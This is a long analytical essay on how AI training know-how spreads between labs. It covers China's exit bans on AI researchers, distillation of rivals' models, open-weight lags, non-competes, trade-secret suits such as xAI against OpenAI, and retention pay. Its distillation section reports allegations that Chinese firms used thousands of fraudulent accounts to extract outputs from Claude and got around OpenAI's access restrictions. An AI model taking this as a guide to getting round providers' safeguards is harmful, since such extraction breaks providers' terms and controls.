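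Computing power is a weak point for Chinese recruiters. Kelvin Sun, who co-founded a platform for finding AI talent, told CNA in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* that top researchers care most about pay, compute and research freedom. He thinks pay gets them to join, but compute and impact keep them. The US still holds most of the chips needed for frontier training, so a researcher from Google may arrive with experience of training runs that the new employer lacks the compute to repeat.

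China has had much less success recruiting foreign researchers. In the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Yet very few of the conference authors working in China earned their first degree in America. Chinese labs that want people with frontier experience must rely almost entirely on Chinese-origin researchers, so anything that makes them reluctant to move will badly hurt recruitment.

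### Permission to leave

Chinese cities pay researchers to come back, but Beijing has been making it harder for them to leave again. In March 2025, officials who feared data leaks, technology theft and poaching reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States. Some engineers also had to report their foreign trips but could still travel.

By May 2026 the advice had become a requirement for some. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* relays a Bloomberg report that people working on strategically important AI projects at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official permission to go abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* adds that officials chose people for their importance to China's AI ambitions, not just for their employer or position.

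In September, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies, but applying such limits to private companies is new. The details come from unnamed sources, and the government has not published a list of the people affected.

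The case that alarmed officials most was Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. It began in China, moved to Singapore in July 2025 and closed its Chinese business. Meta then agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation and reportedly barred the chief executive and the chief scientist from leaving the country. The government eventually ordered Meta to unwind the deal.

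Chinese regulators believed that Manus had damaged the national interest by taking 40 core technical staff and related data abroad. A person close to the company gave the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao a different account, saying that Manus had come under scrutiny in Washington after taking money from the American venture capital firm Benchmark, and that it relied on Claude, which Anthropic had stopped offering to Chinese users.

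Manus's reliance on Claude suggests that its team mainly knew how to build agents on top of another company's model. Beijing was therefore willing to block a $2 billion deal over people who may have known little about pretraining. This is evidence that officials value skilled teams highly, but it doesn't prove that the know-how would have been hard to get another way.

In March 2026, regulators warned MiroMind, another AI company that had moved technical staff abroad. It had arranged Japanese and Singaporean work visas for some of its Chinese researchers so that it could use computing power overseas. Its backer, Chen Tianqiao, responded by separating the Chinese business from the global one. He banned the two from sharing code and cut the movement of staff and data between them. Dai Jifeng, a co-founder who also taught at Tsinghua, had opposed the relocation plan and left. The separation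 blocks the transfer of both codified knowledge and tacit know-how, so MiroMind probably loses much of the benefit of having researchers in several countries.

### The exit rules of 2026

The government then gave part of this a more explicit legal basis. On 31 July 2026, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced new rules that took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text with a translation. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no time limit on these bans, although it limits exit bans for passport fraud, or for crimes abroad against national security,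 to between six months and three years.

Commentators disagree about how far this power extends. Song and Guan (2026), writing for a Chinese law firm in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, say the government must point to a violation and can't bar people from leaving merely because of their job or employer. *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), from CISTEC, a Japanese centre for trade controls, links Article 4 to the reported ban on the head of Manus and treats the rules as a basis for exit bans even where nobody has broken an export law.

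The wording of Article 4 supports Song and Guan's reading. But they note that an older law already allows the government to stop any citizen whose departure may endanger national security or interests, even if that citizen has committed no violation. The new condition therefore gives little protection to someone the government is determined to keep in the country. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, but they can skip both steps if following them might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

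The definition of exporting technology matters a lot to researchers changing jobs. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether remote access, or even a conversation, could count as a transfer, and to get a legal review before an employee joins a competitor overseas. If a conversation does count, a Chinese engineer could break the rules by explaining a controlled training method to new colleagues in California, even without taking any files.

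On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to the list of controlled technologies, 23 of which concern AI. They would cover core technology for models that were trained on sensitive data and have at least 2 trillion parameters, or that rank among the world's top ten. Open-source technology and published research would stay outside the controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must already register such transfers while the ministry takes comments. A change of control to a foreign owner, as in the Manus deal, requires registration. If the ministry adopts the list, more researchers will hold knowledge that could expose them to an exit ban.

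These limits could keep Chinese labs from gaining know-how as well as from losing it. The laser builders Collins studied learned mostly through visits and calls. A researcher who can't travel to California can't learn from people there in person, and a lab that is still behind the leaders probably has more to learn on such trips than to give away. Li Yaqi, who studies Chinese and American AI at a Singapore research school, gave CNA his judgment that as movement slows, "what stops moving is the tacit layer".

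The restrictions may also discourage researchers from returning to China, and encourage ambitious engineers there to leave before they become important enough to need permission. Wu Yi, a former OpenAI researcher, returned to China in 2020 to teach at Tsinghua. In April 2026 he left for Meta's superintelligence lab, reportedly after months of difficult talks with the university. News of the permission requirement came out the next month. A Google researcher with an offer from Alibaba now has to consider whether they could still leave again, as Wu Yi did.

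## Papers, open models and copying as rival channels

Exit bans and job offers affect only the know-how that travels with people. A lab that wants to catch up can also read papers, study open-weight models, train on the answers of a rival's model, buy data from a rival's supplier or steal files. It can even learn something from the fact that a rival's product works. People are the main channel only if they carry more know-how than these other channels do.

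The regression by Mertens and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much know-how spreads between developers and how much stays within one company. They compared Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first year of their data, with GPT-4.5, the best in the last nine months. On their logarithmic scale for test scores, extra compute added 2.9 points, techniques shared across the field added 0.7, and the difference between the two developers added 0.3. Other features of GPT-4.5 subtracted 1.3. Among the smallest models that could reach a modest score, shared and company-specific techniques contributed about equally.

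So ideas that reached everybody mattered about as much as those that companies kept to themselves, or more. But the regression doesn't identify how the shared ideas spread, and some may have moved through hiring. Some of the company-specific advantage may also come from copying. In the regression, Nvidia and Microsoft were about 60 times as compute-efficient as small developers, and both had used larger models to help make small ones.

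### Papers and open-weight models

A paper can spread an idea to every lab in the world on the day it appears. Papers describe methods well but usually describe data and false starts poorly, as Meta's Llama report illustrates. One exception is DeepSeek's R1 paper, which describes two approaches that its team tried and abandoned, so every other lab could learn what hadn't worked.

Rivals may know a paper's findings before it is published. Buck reports in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI*, a post on the blog of the safety organisation Redwood Research, that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew DeepMind's "Chinchilla" scaling laws before DeepMind published them. Buck doesn't say whether they had heard about the results or several labs had run similar experiments.

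Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run, adapt and inspect it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the RAND research institute (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind a model. But the download doesn't include the training data, the monitoring software or records of failed runs. An engineer also can't tell from a finished model how its makers kept the training stable, whereas Collins's physicists could see where the capacitor went by looking at a working laser.

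### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies often use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Helen Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that developers now commonly use it to produce training data, sending a strong model many prompts and training on the replies.

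The most detailed allegations come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The main targets were coding, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and used it as a reward model by having it grade answers against a rubric.

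An experienced researcher brings a sense of what a good answer looks like, and a lab can apparently get some of that by paying for access to a rival's model and using it to grade answers.

Distillation is also faster than hiring a researcher. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The three campaigns yielded little text by the standards of pretraining. Even if each exchange produced 10,000 tokens, a generous guess, the total would be about 165 billion tokens, or roughly 1% of what Meta used to pretrain Llama 3. Distillation can supply examples and grades for post-training, but a lab must still build a base model and keep its chips running. Toner says distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but can't be used to steal a whole model, and she doubts it is the main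 reason Chinese companies keep up.

Just Security gives it more weight, treating the American companies' disclosures as showing that China's apparent efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone" and citing OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic are interested parties, and outsiders can't check how they identified the culprits. Anthropic also used its findings to argue for chip export controls it already supported.

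However, there is independent evidence that the practice is common. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, carried in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip*, found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry. Moise (2026), in *China copiază și la AI. Își antrenează modelele cu cele din SUA*, describes one case. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, released only two months earlier, and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model.

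### Files, suppliers and the product itself

Stolen files can contain almost anything written down. In 2023, for example, hackers got into OpenAI's internal messages. A thief who takes a model's weights gets its abilities at once, without needing the team or the months of work that produced it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen technique can be worth more than a stolen model, because the thief can use it in every later model. But a technique is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

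Labs also share suppliers. Several may buy expert-written examples, practice tasks and ratings from the same company, whose staff learn what each customer wants. The staff could suggest to one lab a kind of task that worked for another, making the two labs' methods more alike without anyone changing jobs. It is unclear how often this happens, since neither suppliers nor labs have reason to talk about it. The risk of theft is better documented. Toner told the senators that hackers had just taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, a major supplier of training data to leading American labs, and that much of it could probably be used to train advanced models.

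Rivals learn less from a product's existence than from any of these, but they all learn it at once. A lab that sees a rival's new kind of model succeed can put more people and chips on the problem with less fear of wasting them, just as Collins's Glasgow physicists persisted once they believed the Russian result.

The ratings in this table are a judgment, based on the evidence above and in earlier sections.

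| Kind of know-how | Papers | Open-weight models | Distillation | Stolen files | Shared suppliers | Product's existence | People who move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That an approach works | High | High | Some | High | Some | High | High |
| Model design and settings | High, if published | Design only | None | High | None | Little | Some |
| Training examples and tasks | Little | Some | High | High | High | None | Some |
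| Failed approaches | Little | None | None | High, if recorded | Little | None | High |
| Code and internal tools | Some | Little | None | High | None | None | Little |
| Judging answers | Little | Some | Some | Some | Some | None | High |
| Judgment about large runs | Little | None | None | Little | None | None | High |

People have the clearest advantage in the last row. In most of the others, a lab has at least one good alternative to hiring.

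### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models are the best test of speed because the dates are fairly clear. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, in January 2025. According to Buck, the project behind o1 had existed since at least November 2023, so OpenAI kept it secret for at least ten months. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew about the method.

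That is hearsay, but if true, it counts against the idea that people who change jobs spread important secrets within weeks. OpenAI's engineers often left for rivals, yet its most valuable idea of the period seems to have stayed inside the company for most of a year.

The release of OpenAI's o1 gave rivals much more information. Anyone could see that a model did better at mathematics and programming when it worked through a problem at length before answering. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of a reasoning model as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, which limited what they could copy. DeepSeek's paper describes a fairly simple recipe, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

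Known moves by researchers can't explain R1. None of the returnees described in the previous section joined DeepSeek, and the Hoover Institution found no OpenAI affiliation among the researchers credited on DeepSeek's early papers. An unrecorded hire or a conversation at a conference could have helped. DeepSeek may also have been working on the idea before o1 came out, in which case four months understates how long the work took.

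R1 may have been further behind o1 than its test scores suggested. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas later open models such as Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that businesses pay Anthropic for. If so, the idea reached China within four months, but the skill needed to make it useful took longer.

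### The open-weight lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. It estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months.

The lag varies with the skill tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in a test of furniture assembly from photographs. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because third-party hosts may run open models badly.

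The capability gap between open-weight and frontier models is an imperfect measure of the gap in know-how. Buck points out that open-weight developers have probably used a lot of distillation, so their models may be better than their own methods could make them, which would make the know-how gap look smaller than it is. But these developers also tend to have less compute, which makes the gap look larger, and nobody knows which effect is bigger. Epoch AI's figures put the training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at about a ninth to a twelfth of GPT-5's, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months later.

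A single hire could produce the short lag that Epoch AI found. Suppose a closed lab perfects a method six months before it releases a model that uses it. A researcher leaves at that point and starts at a rival a month later. If the rival then needs nine months to release its own version, about as long as Meta's new unit spent on its first model, that version would come out four months after the original.

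It would be much harder to keep Chinese open models close behind the leading closed ones through hiring alone. Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have all released strong open models, and the closed lab in the lead keeps changing. Every few months, each of the four would need a well-informed recruit from whichever lab was ahead. Few senior people are known to have moved from American frontier labs to Chinese ones, so hiring probably explains some advances at some labs but not the short lag as a whole.

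### How fast secrets leak

Nobody has measured how quickly training secrets spread, and the available estimates are guesses. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted in Situational Awareness that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. He claimed a spy could get them just by going to a San Francisco party or looking through office windows. Chinese labs had good reasoning models by June 2026, when the 24 months ended, but that doesn't prove anyone leaked the method.

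Buck asked how much an employee of a frontier lab knows that a well-connected outsider doesn't. His median guess is that a job there would be as useful to him as seeing now everything he would otherwise learn over the next two and a half months. Staff he asked at AI companies gave similar answers. But his guess is about information that helps with AI safety, and he considers technical secrets the least important part of it. An engineer who wants to train a better model might value the same job much more.

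A secret also loses value if rivals find other ways to get the same improvement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a secret that halves compute saves as much as about eight months of general progress, and one that cuts it by 20% saves as much as about two and a half months. So a rival might do almost as well by waiting for the field to advance as by spending half a year recruiting someone who knows the smaller secret.

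### Fewer papers

Hiring should matter more as labs publish less. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. Those who moved permanently from universities to industry then wrote 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. The percentage increase in patents is large because so few academics patent anything, and the movers' chance of patenting rose by only 6 percentage points.

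Industry employed 48% of these researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019, but its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. On those numbers, the average industry researcher published about 40% as much as the average academic in 2001 and about 22% as much in 2019.

When a professor's results appear in a journal, a rival can read them for free. If she joins a company and stops publishing, the rival may have to hire her, or someone who has worked with her, to learn the same things. Patents only partly replace the missing publications.

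The data end in about 2021, so they don't cover what has happened at frontier labs since ChatGPT made AI research so valuable commercially. They also include only people who had published at least one paper, which leaves out many engineers. Some labs still publish a great deal. DeepSeek has described its methods in unusual detail, so American researchers can now learn from a Chinese lab without hiring its staff.

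### People as readers

A published method is useless to a lab that can't understand it or get it to work. In 1990, the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term "absorptive capacity" for a company's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the company already knows. Doing its own research therefore helps a company use other people's discoveries as well as make its own.

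A recruit who knows no secrets may still be very valuable for this reason. Samsung's experienced recruits helped it master a chip it already had a licence to make. The DeepSeek researchers who had been at American universities could have learned there how to judge a paper and reproduce its results.

Suppose the published literature contains 100 useful findings, and a lab can get 40 of them to work. Hiring a well-trained graduate lets it use ten more. A recruit from a rival doesn't help the lab use any more of the published findings, but brings five secret ones. If all the findings are equally valuable, the graduate is worth twice as much as the recruit.

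If labs published only half as much, the graduate would add five findings instead of ten, while the recruit from a rival might bring more than five, since her old employer would be keeping more secret. Secrecy therefore shifts a researcher's value from what she has read toward what she learned at her previous lab.

The channels are hard to rank because each can make another more valuable. A skilled hire helps a lab get more out of papers, open models and distilled data, and a lab that has already learned a lot from those sources will understand her advice more quickly. If a lab improves after hiring her and reading a new paper, it may have needed both.

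### Know-how inside AI systems

Toner told the senators that frontier companies increasingly rely on their own models, some of them unreleased, to automate their work. If a model can write training code, run an experiment and work out why it failed, some of the know-how that only people and teams used to hold is stored in the model's weights, which a thief could copy. A rival with access to the model could also distil part of the skill into its own.

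This has probably begun to happen. The campaigns Anthropic described targeted coding, tool use and grading, all of which are useful for training models. A lab short of engineers can also download an open-weight model that writes good code. By Epoch AI's estimates, open-weight models are less than a year behind the best models.

It is hard to tell how much of the work at frontier labs these systems do, because companies choose what to disclose about their progress. Toner wants them to share data on how far they have automated their own research. Even an honest figure for the share of code that a model writes would be self-reported, and it would be a poor measure of judgment. Somebody still has to choose the experiment and decide whether to believe the result. A model also lacks information about which changes recently failed at a lab unless the lab trains it on its internal records or lets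 it read them.

AI assistance could make individual researchers either more or less portable. Buck lists access to the newest models as one advantage of working at a frontier lab, and a researcher loses that access when she leaves, much as the Merrill Lynch analyst lost his assistant. But if her new employer has good models, she may need fewer of her old colleagues, and one hire might achieve what used to require hiring a whole team.

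Buck also expects that a company whose models gave it a clear lead in research would feel less pressure to release them. Rivals would then have no new product to study or distil, and he thinks the gossip between labs might stop too. Rivals would have to steal the company's secrets, rediscover them or hire the people who knew them.

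## Non-competes, trade-secret suits and retention pay

An engineer who leaves an AI lab may take the general skills she would use in any similar job, but not her employer's trade secrets. Under the US federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because rivals don't know it and couldn't easily find it out, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Much of what a researcher knows about training models falls close to the line between general skill and trade secret.

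Suppose a researcher remembers the exact learning-rate schedule that her old lab used for its largest model. American courts have often protected memorised information, so she shouldn't use the schedule if the lab found it through expensive tests and kept it private. If it matches the one Meta published for Llama 3, anyone may use it. Her general sense of when to lower the rate is part of her own skill. But when a new colleague asks her for a starting value, she may suggest one without knowing whether it came from the private schedule, the published one or her general skill.

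Trade-secret law is especially hard to apply to a researcher's memory of failed experiments. Knowledge of what fails can be a trade secret, and the official comments on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, give the example of costly research proving that a process won't work. But a researcher who changes labs could avoid using that knowledge only by recommending tests she expects to fail. Her old employer would also struggle to detect its use, because outsiders can't see which tests a lab has skipped.

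Trade-secret law works best for codified knowledge and worst for the judgment that only a person can carry. A researcher who downloads source code to a personal account in breach of her confidentiality agreement has probably broken the law even if she never opens it again, and a forensic examiner can often establish when she did it.

### California's ban and Michigan's accident

A non-compete is a contract term that bars a researcher from joining a rival for a set period, which lets the employer avoid arguing about what she knows. California has refused to enforce such terms against ordinary employees since 1872, with an exception for owners who sell a business. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* describes two laws that strengthened the ban in January 2024. Workers can now sue over a non-compete, even one they signed in another state, and employers had to tell staff that existing ones were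 void.

California's courts also reject the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, under which a judge elsewhere may restrict an engineer whose new job is so similar to her old one that she would inevitably use her former employer's secrets. A California appeals court declined to adopt the doctrine in 2002 because it would turn ordinary employment agreements into non-competes, as the law firm Beck Reed Riden explains in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*.

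Some scholars think this tolerance of job-hopping made Silicon Valley rich. *Regional Advantage* (1994), by AnnaLee Saxenian, contrasted the Valley's open networks of engineers with the self-contained companies around Boston's Route 128, which fell behind. The lawyer Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that the law helped explain the difference, since Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California banned them. Each company wants to keep its own staff, but all of them gain if engineers spread what they know, and the ban stops any company from using non-competes to hold on to its engineers.

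Gilson's mechanism is plausible, but a comparison of two regions can't establish it, because Silicon Valley also had Stanford, military contracts and a different mix of products. A 2006 study by Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer did find unusually high mobility among computer workers in California, inside and outside the Valley, but not in the state's other industries. California's ban on non-competes applied to those industries too, so it can't have been enough on its own to produce high mobility.

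Michigan offers a better test because it changed its law by mistake. Its legislature repealed a decades-old ban on non-competes in 1985 while overhauling antitrust law, according to FindLaw's *Non-Compete Agreements Take a Toll on Specialized Technical Workers, MIT Researcher Finds*. Companies hadn't lobbied for the change, so it probably wasn't a response to a trend in how often inventors were moving.

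*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to track when inventors changed employers. It compared the change in mobility in Michigan after the state began enforcing non-competes in 1985 with the change over the same years in states that still didn't enforce them, and allowed for upheavals in the car industry. Mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to the other states. The drop was roughly twice as large for inventors with company-specific skills and for those who specialised in a narrow field.

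An 8% drop means that 92 of every 100 inventors who would have changed employers still did. But Marx and colleagues couldn't see who had signed a non-compete, so the effect on those who had was probably larger. They could also detect a move only if the inventor patented at both companies. The result for specialists seems the most relevant to AI, because only a lab's direct rivals can make full use of its experts in very large training runs.

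A follow-up paper, *Regional disadvantage* (Singh, Fleming and Marx, 2018), found that enforcing non-competes also drove inventors out of Michigan to states that didn't enforce them, and that inventors with higher-impact work were especially likely to leave. A state that helps its companies keep employees this way may therefore lose some of its best inventors to other states.

### Waiting periods in Britain and China

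British courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than necessary. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had non-competes of up to a year, while some who worked on Gemini had six months. Google kept paying them and said it used such terms selectively. Long notice periods can add to the wait, since an employer may put someone on "garden leave", paying them but keeping them away from work. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that staff were contacting him in despair about how to escape.

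These terms haven't stopped researchers from leaving DeepMind in large numbers, but they can make what a leaver knows less current.

Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others who handle confidential information. Employers must pay monthly compensation, but this can be far less than the full salary that Google reportedly paid. Large technology companies enforce these terms. Chinese media reported in 2024 that Alibaba had taken Zhou Chang, who had led work on its Qwen models, to arbitration after he joined ByteDance. An engineer changing jobs within China therefore faces more legal obstacles than one in California, although some American officials fear that know-how will flow to China.

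The United States has no general federal ban on non-competes. The FTC adopted one in April 2024, but a Texas judge struck it down that August, before it took effect. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025 and began challenging individual employers' agreements instead. State law still decides most cases, and many leading labs do most of their work in California.

### xAI against its engineer

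Trade-secret suits matter more where employers can't use non-competes. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that Li sold about $7 million of his shares, quit three days later, and then admitted in writing, with a lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets. xAI also alleged that he had uploaded its entire code base to a personal account. In its *Complaint* (2025), xAI accused him of breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful access to computer data and fraud.

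Within a week, Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection. It also barred him from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with their staff, until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession was gone. OpenAI withdrew its offer.

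For Li, this worked much like a short non-compete in a state that bans them, and xAI had some control over when it ended. But the condition was about files. An examiner can confirm that Li no longer has the code, but nobody can remove what he learned by writing it. In June 2026, Heise's *AI secrets* reported that the suit against him and an FBI investigation were still under way.

### xAI against OpenAI

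xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025. Eight of its staff had left for OpenAI at about the same time, and xAI alleged that another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied code to his own device and that a finance executive had taken knowledge of its data-centre plans. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. xAI had described what its former employees did, but "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself", she wrote, as quoted by North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026). She gave xAI a chance to amend its complaint but refused it a six-month pause to look for evidence.

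According to Mondaq, the final version of xAI's case depended on one allegation, that Li had described the reinforcement learning and post-training methods behind xAI's Grok 4 model in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin found that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI's engineers knew they were hearing a trade secret, since a "confidential" label on a slide could have meant several things. Lin also found that even if Li did disclose secrets, merely receiving them wasn't enough to make OpenAI liable.

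The judge dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time without permission to amend. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her concern that a different ruling could make employers liable whenever they asked candidates about past work. Blumberg reports in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* that in July xAI gave notice of appeal and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs.

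Know-how may still have moved despite these rulings. Lin decided only that xAI's allegations, even if true, didn't amount to a claim against OpenAI. If Li did explain Grok's methods in that presentation, OpenAI could have learned them from somebody it never employed, much as Collins's laser builders learned from visitors. Studies that count job changes would miss such a transfer.

### Proving that a rival used a secret

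If the case had gone further, xAI would have needed to show what OpenAI did with xAI's trade secrets. In older software cases, odd bugs that appeared in both programs sometimes revealed copying, but a model's answers are much less likely to reveal whose code was used to train it.

Beck Reed Riden suggests drawing on a 2019 case between the self-driving car companies WeRide and AllRide. WeRide accused its former chief executive and its head of hardware of copying its code and founding AllRide. WeRide's expert said AllRide couldn't have independently built the abilities it demonstrated ten weeks after a key employee left WeRide. AllRide had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide, the only place where WeRide's code would have been useful. The judge thought this evidence was enough to grant an injunction.

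Speed is much weaker evidence in AI. By the same reasoning, DeepSeek's quick response to o1 might look suspicious, although no known hire explains it. A rival can improve quickly because of a new paper, more chips or work it began a year earlier. The rival holds the records that would distinguish these explanations. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) describes Lin's view that a company should investigate before it sues.

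xAI's early success against Li also hurt its case against OpenAI, as Beck Reed Riden points out. Because the order kept him from starting work there, xAI couldn't plausibly argue that he had used its code on the job.

### Apple and other cases

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July 2026, has gone better for the former employer than xAI's suit, though it concerns consumer hardware rather than model training. Apple alleges that Chang Liu, a former engineer, kept a company laptop and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. It also alleges that Tang Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief and an Apple veteran, asked candidates to bring real parts to interviews for "show and tell". Such requests would be evidence that OpenAI actively collected confidential material, which xAI couldn't show.

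The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports that, at a hearing on 14 October, the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, and to have copies made of 14 employees' devices. OpenAI denies the allegations and has accused a former employee who returned to Apple of sending more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts.

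Even in this case, it remains difficult to prove that trade secrets were used. Apple's forensic expert concluded that Liu used a file of trade secrets in March 2026, while OpenAI's expert found no evidence of the alleged use, according to Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026). The judge ordered OpenAI to hand over interview guides and other hiring records but has so far refused Apple's broader requests to see what its former staff built at OpenAI.

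In April 2026 a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction in a suit between two suppliers of labelled data. The order barred one from using or disclosing information it had allegedly obtained while interviewing and hiring the other's employee (Mealey's, *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms*, 2026). Federal courts received 1,552 new trade-secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than the year before, though most had nothing to do with frontier labs. The best-documented AI cases all involve files, parts or plans, partly because those leave evidence, so we can learn very little from them about how much unwritten judgment people take with them when they change jobs.

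### Paying people to stay

Labs that can't stop researchers from leaving can still make it expensive to leave. Most labs grant shares that vest, which means employees earn them in instalments, commonly over four years, and lose the rest if they leave. A researcher with $20 million of shares vesting evenly over four years would give up $15 million by leaving after one year. If the shares had tripled in value by then, she would give up $45 million, so shares in a fast-growing company give employees more reason to stay than their value when granted suggests.

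Shares give employees less reason to stay once they have vested and the company allows their sale. Li, for example, allegedly sold shares shortly before he resigned. Under OpenAI's old terms, people who left could lose even their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped those terms in May 2024 after a public outcry.

Terms that help recruiting can also weaken retention. New staff often have to wait a year before any shares vest. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped its waiting period, which it had already cut to six months. The change makes an offer more attractive to nervous recruits, but they also lose less by leaving early.

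Bonuses spread over time work in a similar way. In August 2025, during Meta's hiring campaign, The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving about 1,000 researchers and engineers special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, in instalments over two years.

An outside offer of the size that Altman attributed to Meta can defeat all of this. A rival that pays $100 million can replace the researcher's $15 million of unvested shares and still leave her $85 million better off. Matching the offer could cost her employer far more than it costs the rival. If 30 colleagues are about as good as she is, fairness might require the employer to pay them all the same amount, at a cost of $3 billion, while the rival pays only for the person it wants. Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers partly for this reason, and it has kept its staff better than most, so money can't be the only reason people stay.

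### Who should bear the loss

The case for letting employers restrict departures rests on Arrow's worry that leaks discourage research, a worry that seems exaggerated for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have invested enormous sums in research in California, which doesn't enforce non-competes, and they probably wouldn't have done so if departures took away most of the benefit.

Weak protection may also lead to secrecy, because a lab that can't keep its researchers may publish less and tell each of them less about what colleagues are doing. But DeepMind has used both non-competes and stricter publication rules, so companies that can restrict departures don't necessarily become more open.

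Suits over copied files seem the easiest restriction to defend, since they protect documents without stopping researchers from using their own skill. A long non-compete also protects information, but it does stop researchers from using their skill, and extending it brings diminishing benefits. In the earlier example of a recruit who knew 16 dead ends, waiting six months reduces the value of her list from 16% of a training run to 12%. Waiting another six months reduces it only to 9%, while doubling the time she is kept from useful research.

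## Personnel security inside AI labs

Personnel security covers the vetting, access limits and monitoring that labs use to stop staff from taking or leaking protected knowledge while they still work there. It starts earlier than lawsuits and retention pay, which mostly matter once a researcher is thinking about leaving.

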